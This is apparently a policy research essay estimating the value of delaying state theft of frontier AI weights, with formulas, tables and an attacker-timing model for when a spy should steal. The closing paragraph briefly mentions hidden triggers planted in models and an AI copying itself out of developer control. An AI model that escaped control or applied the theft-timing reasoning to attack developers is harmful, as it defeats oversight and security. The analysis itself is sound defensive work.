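The best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models are now improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

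METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore put the AI multiplier on overall progress at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier they had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now think that at some point in 2027 AI will probably be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers.

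Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks those chips explain so much of the speed-up that AI itself accounts for less than half. The multiplier would then be less than about 1.45. This distinction matters for a thief because stealing the model doesn't bring the chips.

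IFP noted in August that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own tests did. Outsiders can't settle this because much of METR's evidence remains secret. Still, several other signs point the same way as METR's estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

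Whether the multiplier keeps rising depends largely on how well AI can judge which experiments are worth running. AI already writes much of the code for experiments, but people still have to decide which ones to run. IFP cites a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23%. However, that problem had a measurable score, which many research decisions lack.

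ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this matters. The article adapts Lifland and colleagues' model so that the hardest-to-measure kind of judgment improves only a sixth as fast as other research skills. AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. On the slower path, a theft in 2027 would speed up a rival's research much less.

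Suppose that at the end of 2026 a Chinese company's own models already multiply its rate of progress by 1.3. If Anthropic's best model would multiply it by 1.7, stealing that model three months earlier is worth 1.2 months of progress. If Tadepalli is right, it is worth less than half a month. This gain is a modest addition to the early access itself. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the stolen model's help with research could soon become the most valuable part of a theft. They also expect China could probably steal the recipe for training such a model, and maybe the weights.

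### Would a lead be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that every month of lead would matter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his essay as capturing the essence of the view it opposes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of thinking.) Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A lead of a year or two would then bring complete military dominance. If progress were fast enough, even a few months might be sufficient, for example by letting the leader disable an enemy's forces through hacking.

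Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. To fit 20 years of progress at the old pace into an eight-month lead, AI would have to speed up progress 30-fold, and for a three-month lead, 80-fold. Current estimates are that AI makes progress less than double the old pace. The leader would also have to turn its research into weapons during those months.

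Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to take control of everyone else. They point out that there may be no single step in capability that provides it. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. A leader might have to be 15 levels ahead, and several things would make that difficult:

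- Each improvement may cost more than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models.
- Rivals can steal the weights, and companies can't yet prevent the most capable states from doing so.
- A country that fears domination can sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.
- If AI improves itself very quickly, the leader may lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage.

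They don't consider any of these points conclusive. The first would fail if AI kept finding better algorithms without needing ever more computing power. The second depends on how soon thieves can act. If progress were 30 times as fast and a developer could delay every theft by eight months, rivals couldn't catch up by stealing alone. So delaying thefts makes a decisive lead more likely, but only at a speed of progress nobody has yet observed.

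A short lead could be dangerous even if it isn't decisive, because governments act on what they believe. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a scenario in which everyone expects the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. At best, the danger would push both sides towards a deal. In this scenario, better security could make China more desperate, because stealing the model is one of its less violent ways to avoid falling behind.

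### How fast can armies use a new model?

A better model has to reach spies, soldiers or weapons before it changes the balance between states. The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that a lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" to the military, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into tools that people trust in operations. Armed forces need clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may authorise what, and they have to connect new software to systems that weren't designed for it. Most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut.

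The history of earlier technologies suggests the same conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Ding and Dafoe, who think countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A stolen model can help engineers design a drone, but factories still have to build thousands of them.

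Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting that its models will be one or two years behind and trying to put them into factories, drones and missile systems sooner than the United States does. A government with that plan has less reason to care whether it steals a model in month 2 or month 5. The plan would work badly if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because a lag of one or two years would then mean a huge difference in capability.

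Anthropic's *2028*, by contrast, claims that when a model becomes capable of something new in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field that capability in "weeks, not years". The paper notes that China's army has acquired DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that the army uses commercial models, but not that it can field them within weeks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the paper's proposals, which include tighter export controls and action against distillation.

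A few months could most plausibly decide the outcome in hacking. A state's hackers already have computers, targets and often access to foreign networks, so they could start using a better model within days. Analysts could likewise use one to translate and sort intercepted messages. A new kind of drone would take much longer, because it needs a factory, trained operators and tactics. Updating the software of drones an army already flies would fall somewhere in between, and The Cipher Brief mentions Ukraine as an example of fast adaptation on the battlefield.

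A delay of three months could therefore take away a real advantage in espionage and cyberattacks. It is much less likely to decide a war, unless hacking alone could cripple a country's forces. Speed of adoption could also matter more than the date of the theft. An army that needs one year to put a model to use will be ready nine months before an army that needs two, even if it gets the model three months later. Estes similarly argues that once models are good enough, a three-month gap can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using them.

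### What a lead buys for safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines a country that pauses for six months during very fast progress to make sure it can control its AI. It could do this with a two-year lead, but would probably keep racing if its lead were only two months. Anthropic likewise expects that companies in a close race would skip safety tests and that governments would hesitate to require them.

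IFP wants American companies to use a longer lead to move some computing power from automated AI research to safety and security work. It estimates that the current lead over China is about eight months. Much tighter chip controls would add several months, and stopping distillation would add about seven, according to an industry estimate. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Anthropic suggests that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Both figures depend on policies that the government may not adopt, and IFP warns that a theft of weights could quickly erase the lead.

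A leader that slows down also has to delay theft for at least as long, or a rival will catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to make AI safer. An eight-month lead is too short to provide that much time, even with perfect security.

Slowing down by a useful amount is also hard. Anthropic has delayed training its next AI model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

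The model simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute rises, the simulated AI gets better at writing code and choosing experiments. That speeds up research, which improves the algorithms and raises effective compute again. The supply of chips grows on a fixed schedule.

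The modellers also need to know how much effective compute AI needs before it can take over all coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, at first estimated this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. They now prefer the speed-up that AI already gives software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up, estimate how often the result doubles, and extend the trend. If AI made engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the result would be 0.5, and after one doubling they would work twice as fast as they would without AI.

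Delaying one training run barely disturbs this loop. Researchers keep working with the models they have, and when the run begins they can presumably use whatever they discovered in those six weeks. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low. If the estimate is roughly right, the pause also shortens Anthropic's long-run lead by only days, although a rival gains up to six weeks on the delayed model.

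Delaying the use of new models in AI research has more effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

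*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each late AI model makes its successors late too. The delay is still only a few months because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

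A rival that steals a model, however, doesn't have to wait before using it. If a developer keeps a new model out of its own research for 60 days and a rival steals it on day 10, the rival can use it for research up to 50 days before the developer does. A waiting period is therefore safe only if the developer can delay theft until it ends.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe. No plausible American lead is that long. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If Lifland is right, delaying a theft by a few months can't provide enough time alone, but it might cover part of a negotiation. A lead may also help to start negotiations.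 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Cipher Brief, said that China was willing to talk about AI because the United States was ahead.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In the early nuclear race, spies shortened the United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The United States first tested that design a month later, and the Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. Historians, including David Holloway, generally estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, which fits that estimate.

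Soviet spies had the design of the atomic bomb before the first American test, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build one. It had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, and a shortage of uranium delayed it more than a lack of knowledge. The stolen design was like an AI company's research methods, and uranium was like today's chips. Stealing a model's weights is closer to stealing a finished bomb, because a rival with enough chips can use them almost at once.

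The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, and without the spies it might have had one for five or six. It never used the bomb in war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms the Soviet Union rejected. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning but supplied the city by air instead of attacking. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea. It also had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later.

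The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union or even stop the Soviets from tightening their hold on Eastern Europe. This is evidence that a few months' lead in AI would not be decisive, although a less restrained government might have used the monopoly differently.

The year or two that the spies saved may still have mattered. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, a few months after the Soviet test. Historians count the bomb among the reasons he became bolder, along with the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea. If the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb until 1951, the war might have started later or not at all.

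American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month. A government that plans to use an eight-month lead in AI for safety work could make the same mistake, especially if it doesn't know that someone has stolen the model.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is weakest on the strongest argument about AI, which is that AI could speed up its own development. A bomb can't help physicists design the next one. If AI made progress five times as fast, a four-year monopoly would bring 20 years of progress at the old pace, which matches the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. If it made progress 1.7 times as fast, an eight-month monopoly would bring about 14 months of progress.

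## How can the value of a delay be calculated?

The value of three more months of protection depends on when a theft would otherwise happen, when the thief would have an equal model anyway, how fast other people improve their defences, and how much harm the thief could do in the meantime. A short formula can combine these factors. Most of the inputs below are illustrative, so the results show how the value changes with the inputs and don't estimate the harm from any real theft.

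### Harm that continues month after month

Suppose a thief uses a stolen model for a steady stream of attacks, such as break-ins at poorly defended companies. On the day the developer completes the model, these attacks would do harm at a rate of *h* per month. Hardening then makes the same model less and less effective, so that by month *t* the rate has fallen to

*h* e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* (tau) is the number of months hardening takes to cut the rate to 37% of its earlier level. If *τ* is 3, the rate halves about every two months.

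A theft adds harm only between month *d*, when the thief gets the weights, and month *r*, when it would have had an equal model without stealing. Adding up the harm over those months gives

added harm = *hτ*(e^(−*d*/*τ*) − e^(−*r*/*τ*))

for *d* below *r*, and nothing for a later theft. Without hardening, the added harm is simply *h* times the *r* − *d* months of early access. The table uses *h* = 1 and *r* = 6.

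| Month of theft | Added harm, no hardening | Added harm, *τ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody hardens anything, delaying the theft from month 0 to month 3 halves the added harm, from 6 to 3. With hardening, the same delay cuts the added harm by 73%, from 2.59 to 0.70, but prevents less harm in total (1.90 instead of 3). It prevents less because hardening makes the first three months, which the delay removes, less harmful. The percentage cut is larger because hardening reduces harm even more in the later months, which remain after the delay.

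Hardening also makes the first months of a delay worth more than later ones. The first month prevents 0.85, the third 0.44 and the sixth 0.16. A defence that holds for one month therefore prevents a third of the added harm.

Three months is an optimistic value of *τ* for some software. Of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported by late May 2026, at least 61% were still open more than five months later, as far as the company knew. If harm fell in proportion to the number of open flaws, *τ* would be at least 11 months. The three-month delay would then cut the added harm by 57%, from 4.62 to 2.00. Harm could fall faster or slower than this, because maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, but an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

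### A single attack

Some thieves want to carry out one large attack. If such a thief attacks as soon as it has the weights, the harm is *h* e^(−*d*/*τ*), where *h* now stands for the harm of an attack in month 0. A three-month delay then removes 63% of the harm if *τ* is 3 and 24% if *τ* is 11.

If defenders don't harden their systems during a three-month delay, the attack does the same damage three months later. The delay still has some value, but not much. If people count harm a year from now as 10% less bad than harm today, a three-month delay is worth about 2.6% of the damage.

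The thief would presumably attack in month *r* even without a theft, once it had an equal model of its own. If *τ* is 3 and *r* is 6, that later attack would cause harm of 0.14. The theft therefore adds 0.86 if it happens in month 0 and 0.23 if in month 3, again a reduction of 73%. Without hardening, the theft adds no damage and only brings the attack forward.

A delay reduces the harm from a stream of attacks even if everybody wastes the extra time, because the thief has fewer months in which to do harm. But it is worth almost nothing against a single attack unless defenders use the extra time before the attack comes. A developer that keeps its weights safe for three more months, but tells nobody what the model can break into, therefore gains very little against a single attack. Faster hardening can also replace a longer delay. In this formula, halving *τ* to 1.5 months reduces the harm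 of an attack in month 3 to 0.14, just as delaying the attack until month 6 would.

### Adding uncertainty

In practice, a developer doesn't know when a theft will happen or whether the model is dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that the model is above a capability threshold, and *m* the chance of a theft in any month if none has happened yet. For a stream of attacks, the expected rate of harm in month *t* is then

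*q* × *h* e^(−*t*/*τ*) × (1 − (1 − *m*)^*t*)

where the last factor is the chance that somebody has already stolen the model. Adding this up from month 0 to month *r* gives the expected harm.

Dean's standard for protecting weights is a 95% chance of holding for two months, which gives an *m* of 2.5% for the class of attacker that the defence is meant to stop. A stronger attacker would have a better chance. Dean also polled security professionals, who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If that means a 90% chance between the forecast's publication in April 2025 and the end of 2029, the monthly chance is about 4% for the whole American industry. It could be much higher for a company that a top-tier state has singled out.

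Suppose *q* is 50%, *m* is 10%, *τ* is 3 and *r* is 6. The expected harm is 0.24, far below the 2.59 from a theft that was certain to happen in month 0, because the model may be harmless, there is a 53% chance that nobody steals it within six months, and many of the possible thefts would come late. Security that halves *m* to 5% lowers the expected harm by 0.11, to 0.13. The next table shows how much harm halving *m* would prevent as one input changes at a time.

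| Input | Starting value | Range | Harm prevented by halving *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is above the threshold, *q* | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Hardening time, *τ* | 3 months | 1.5 to 11 months | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Monthly chance of theft before the improvement, *m* | 10% | 5% to 20% | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Catch-up lag, *r* | 6 months | 3 to 9 months | 0.06 to 0.14 |

The chance that the model is dangerous changes the estimate most, by a factor of nine, and the catch-up lag changes it least. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which are partly guesses. For a small group that might otherwise wait 20 months for dangerous biological help, *r* would matter more, especially because hardening in biology is slow.

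The table leaves out *h* because doubling *h* doubles every result, but *h* is probably the most uncertain input. A gang using a model for fraud might do $10 million of damage a month, while an attacker who shut down a power network might do $10 billion. No plausible error in the other inputs would change the answer a thousandfold. A developer therefore learns more about the value of security by finding out what its model can do than by refining its estimate of when rivals will catch up.

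Uncertainty about *r* mainly affects how long a delay is worth aiming for. The value of one more month of protection is roughly

*q* × (chance that *r* is later than *d*) × *h* e^(−*d*/*τ*)

This example assumes a fixed date of theft, no hardening, and a model that is certain to be dangerous. If *r* is known to be 6, moving the theft from month 3 to month 6 prevents three months of harm, and moving it from month 6 to month 9 prevents none. If *r* is equally likely to be 3 or 9, each of these delays prevents 1.5 months of harm on average. Protection that lasts beyond the best estimate of *r* therefore has some value when *r* is uncertain. But if the example includes hardening, with *τ* at 3, the delay from month 6 to month 9 prevents only 0.13 months of harm on average, because defenders have already fixed most of what the thief could attack.

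### What strong security costs in lead

Security can also slow the developer's own work. If it makes a new model *s* months late, the rival has *s* more months to catch up. Judged by lead alone, the security is worthwhile only if it adds more than *s* months of effective lead (the smaller of *d* and *r*). With *r* at 8, raising *d* from 2 to 6 adds four months, which leaves a net gain of three after a one-month slowdown. Raising *d* from 7 to 11 adds only one month, because the rival catches up in month 8 anyway, so a one-month slowdown cancels the gain.

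This rule is cautious, because a thief also has to wait for the delayed model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. The developer loses the full *s* months only against rivals that don't depend on its work, including other American companies.

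However, if security slows every generation, the lost time accumulates, while the delay in theft stays the same length. Suppose security raises *d* from 2 to 6 but makes each generation take a month longer, and the rival works independently at its old pace. The rival's *r* then falls by one month per generation, from 8 to 2 after six generations. At that point, the developer's lead is the same as it would have been without the extra security. If the slowdown is half a month, this takes twelve generations. A rival that catches up mainly by copying would slow down too, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

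Nobody seems to have published a measurement of *s*. Anthropic's delay to its next model gives a rough figure for a one-off improvement. Dario Amodei writes that the delay was mainly to gain time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends), in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, and about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

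Security accounts for only part of the six weeks. A commenter on the same post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, in which case the pause set Anthropic back less. Anthropic may also lose less of its long-run lead than the length of the pause suggests, because researchers keep working with the models they already have. On the other hand, the length of the pause doesn't reflect everything Anthropic gave up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the work that advances its models.

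The everyday cost of working under top-level security is harder to estimate. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what it might involve:

- The developer's research network has no connection to the outside world.
- The weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, which run only code that the developer has tested and signed.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.
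- New data from outside waits in isolation until software and people have checked it.

The third measure could be the most burdensome. Developers that train one model across several sites have to exchange data between them constantly. The draft acknowledges that this may be infeasible under the limit, and offers a speculative alternative of carrying updates between sites once a day. It also proposes ways to reduce the burden elsewhere, such as letting AI models run research experiments on the wider network, outside the enclaves. It doesn't say how many months a developer would lose.

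Google DeepMind already cites harm to innovation as a reason for weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its reasons for recommending only the second security level for models that could manipulate people, which include the "substantial costs to innovation" of stronger measures. For models that automate AI research, DeepMind recommends the fourth level but says that the whole field has to adopt it. That condition makes sense if the main drawback of stronger security is losing a lead over competitors, because no company falls behind the others if all of them slow down equally.

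Cost is a smaller obstacle. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. The full-scale cost is less than twice what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra in 2023. A secure centre for training frontier models would presumably cost far more.

A developer could lose less of its lead by preparing strong security in advance and switching it on only for dangerous models. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to reach the point, by 2028 or 2029, where they can switch it on within six months of deciding to. Preparation has to start years earlier because buildings and secure chips take that long. AI Lab Watch, which tracks safety at AI companies, warns that a company can't just begin operating at the fifth level when it needs to, and that getting there in less than a couple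 of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

Switching security on selectively makes sense because its value depends heavily on *q*. In the earlier example, halving the monthly chance of theft prevented harm of 0.11*h*. If doing so loses half a month of lead and regains none, it is worthwhile when *h* is at least 4.4 times as bad as losing a month of lead. That threshold falls to 2.5 times for a model that is 90% likely to be dangerous and rises to 22 times for one that is 10% likely to be.

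### An attacker who can wait

A state that has found a way into a developer's systems doesn't have to steal the first model it sees. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analyse a similar choice. Their attacker has a "resource", meaning a way to exploit a weakness in a particular target. Using it may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, the target may fix the weakness first. Three things determine the best moment:

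- Persistence (*P*) is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does use it now.
- The stakes are what the attacker would gain from using it now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often high stakes occur, but not when they will next occur.

The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *u* be the chance that they do in a given period, *g* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. If the stakes are high enough, the attacker gains *g* and keeps a resource worth *V* with probability *S*. Otherwise, it gains nothing and keeps the resource with probability *P*. So

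*V* = *u*(*g* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*

which gives

*V* = *ug* / (1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*))

The attacker picks the threshold that makes *V* largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a *w* of 0.9 per year and stakes that depend on the roll of a die.

| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest roll worth acting on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 (always act) |
| 80% | 40% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 (always act) |

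Waiting is safer when persistence is high, but high stealth makes it pointless because the attacker can act now and probably act again later. The attacker also has more reason to wait when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the die's six faces have values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the lowest roll worth acting on in the table's second row rises from 3 to 4.

Two of Axelrod and Iliev's cases show the difference. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, relied on four unknown flaws, and somebody might have fixed any of them, so its persistence was low. But it was very stealthy and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. In 2010, China cut off exports of rare-earth metals to put pressure on Japan over a detained fishing captain. China's control of the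 market would probably have lasted for years, but it couldn't use that control secretly. Other countries then invested in mines elsewhere, and China couldn't apply the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute.

For a theft of weights, the resource is the way in and the stakes are the value of the newest model. The choice differs from the die in one respect, since the attacker can expect the next model to be better. Suppose the current model is worth 1 to the attacker and the next one *v*. Over a few months, discounting hardly matters. Stealing now is worth 1 + *Sv*, because the attacker may be able to come back. Waiting is worth *Pv*. The attacker should therefore wait if

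*v*(*P* − *S*) > 1

If the way in has an 80% chance of surviving unused (*P*) and a 20% chance of surviving a theft (*S*), the attacker should wait only if the next model is worth at least 1.7 times as much as the current one. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese spies expect to get only one chance, so *S* is close to zero. Agent-2 is worth about four times as much to them as Agent-1, measured by extra research progress, so they should wait if their way in has more than a 25% chance of surviving until Agent-2 is ready. An intruder who expects to go unnoticed should not wait. With *P* at 80% and *S* at 70%, the next model would have to be worth ten times as much as the current one to justify waiting.

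The choice of defence therefore affects when the attacker steals. Better detection lowers *S*, which gives the attacker a reason to save its one chance for a more valuable model, whereas frequent changes to the developer's systems lower *P*, which gives the attacker a reason to steal a weaker model early. A developer that relies on detection alone may go a year without a theft and then lose its best model.

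An announcement of stronger security also lowers *P*. By this logic, an attacker with a way into Anthropic's systems had reason to use it soon after 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company was improving the protection of its weights before training the next model. If the thief took an existing model and then lost access, Anthropic would still be better off than if it had lost the next one.

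AI may be making attackers less patient in general. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of browser flaws within three years, which put persistence, *P*, close to 100%. They predicted that more searching for flaws would lower *P* and lead attackers to wait less before using the flaws they had found. AI models that find thousands of flaws should have this effect.

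They also warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. The lack of any confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state is weak evidence that *m* is low, because states may have had ways in that they didn't think were worth using yet.

This would be hard to turn into a forecast. Outsiders can't observe *P* or *S* for a secret way into a company, and Axelrod and Iliev don't estimate either in their case studies. They also leave out the defender's response. A developer that expects an attacker to wait for a particular model can strengthen its defences just before it finishes that model, and an attacker that expects this will attack earlier.

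### What the calculations leave out

A patient attacker also makes the formula for a single attack unreliable, because that formula assumes that the thief strikes at once. If a state steals a model in month 1 but holds it for a crisis that comes in month 5, delaying the theft until month 4 prevents nothing, while delaying it until month 6 prevents the attack during the crisis. The value of a delay then depends on the date of the crisis, which neither the developer nor the thief knows.

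The table changes one input at a time, but in reality the inputs are correlated. Attackers try hardest to steal the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless, with a 5% monthly chance of theft, or dangerous, with a 15% chance. The average chance is 10%, as in the starting case, but the expected harm is 0.34 instead of 0.24, so a calculation that uses averages would miss almost a third of the expected harm.

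The harm per month may also rise after a theft, at least for a while. The thief needs time to set the model up and learn what it can do, and may share copies with other groups or lose control of them. If harm grows faster than defenders can harden their systems, the later months are the worst, and a short delay removes only the mildest part. Hardening may also be uneven. One important fix can remove most of the danger in a day, and a delay that ends the day before the fix is worth very little.

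Each formula covers one model and one thief. A continuing breach would also give the thief the next model, and the thief's gains in AI research (the AI R&D multiplier) can last beyond month *r*, the formula's cutoff. The same intruder may also take research methods, which would make *r* earlier and protecting the weights less valuable.

Counting only the months by which a theft is delayed understates the value of security. The measures that Thiergart and colleagues propose would also make it harder for spies to sabotage a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and many of them would help against an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the developer's control.
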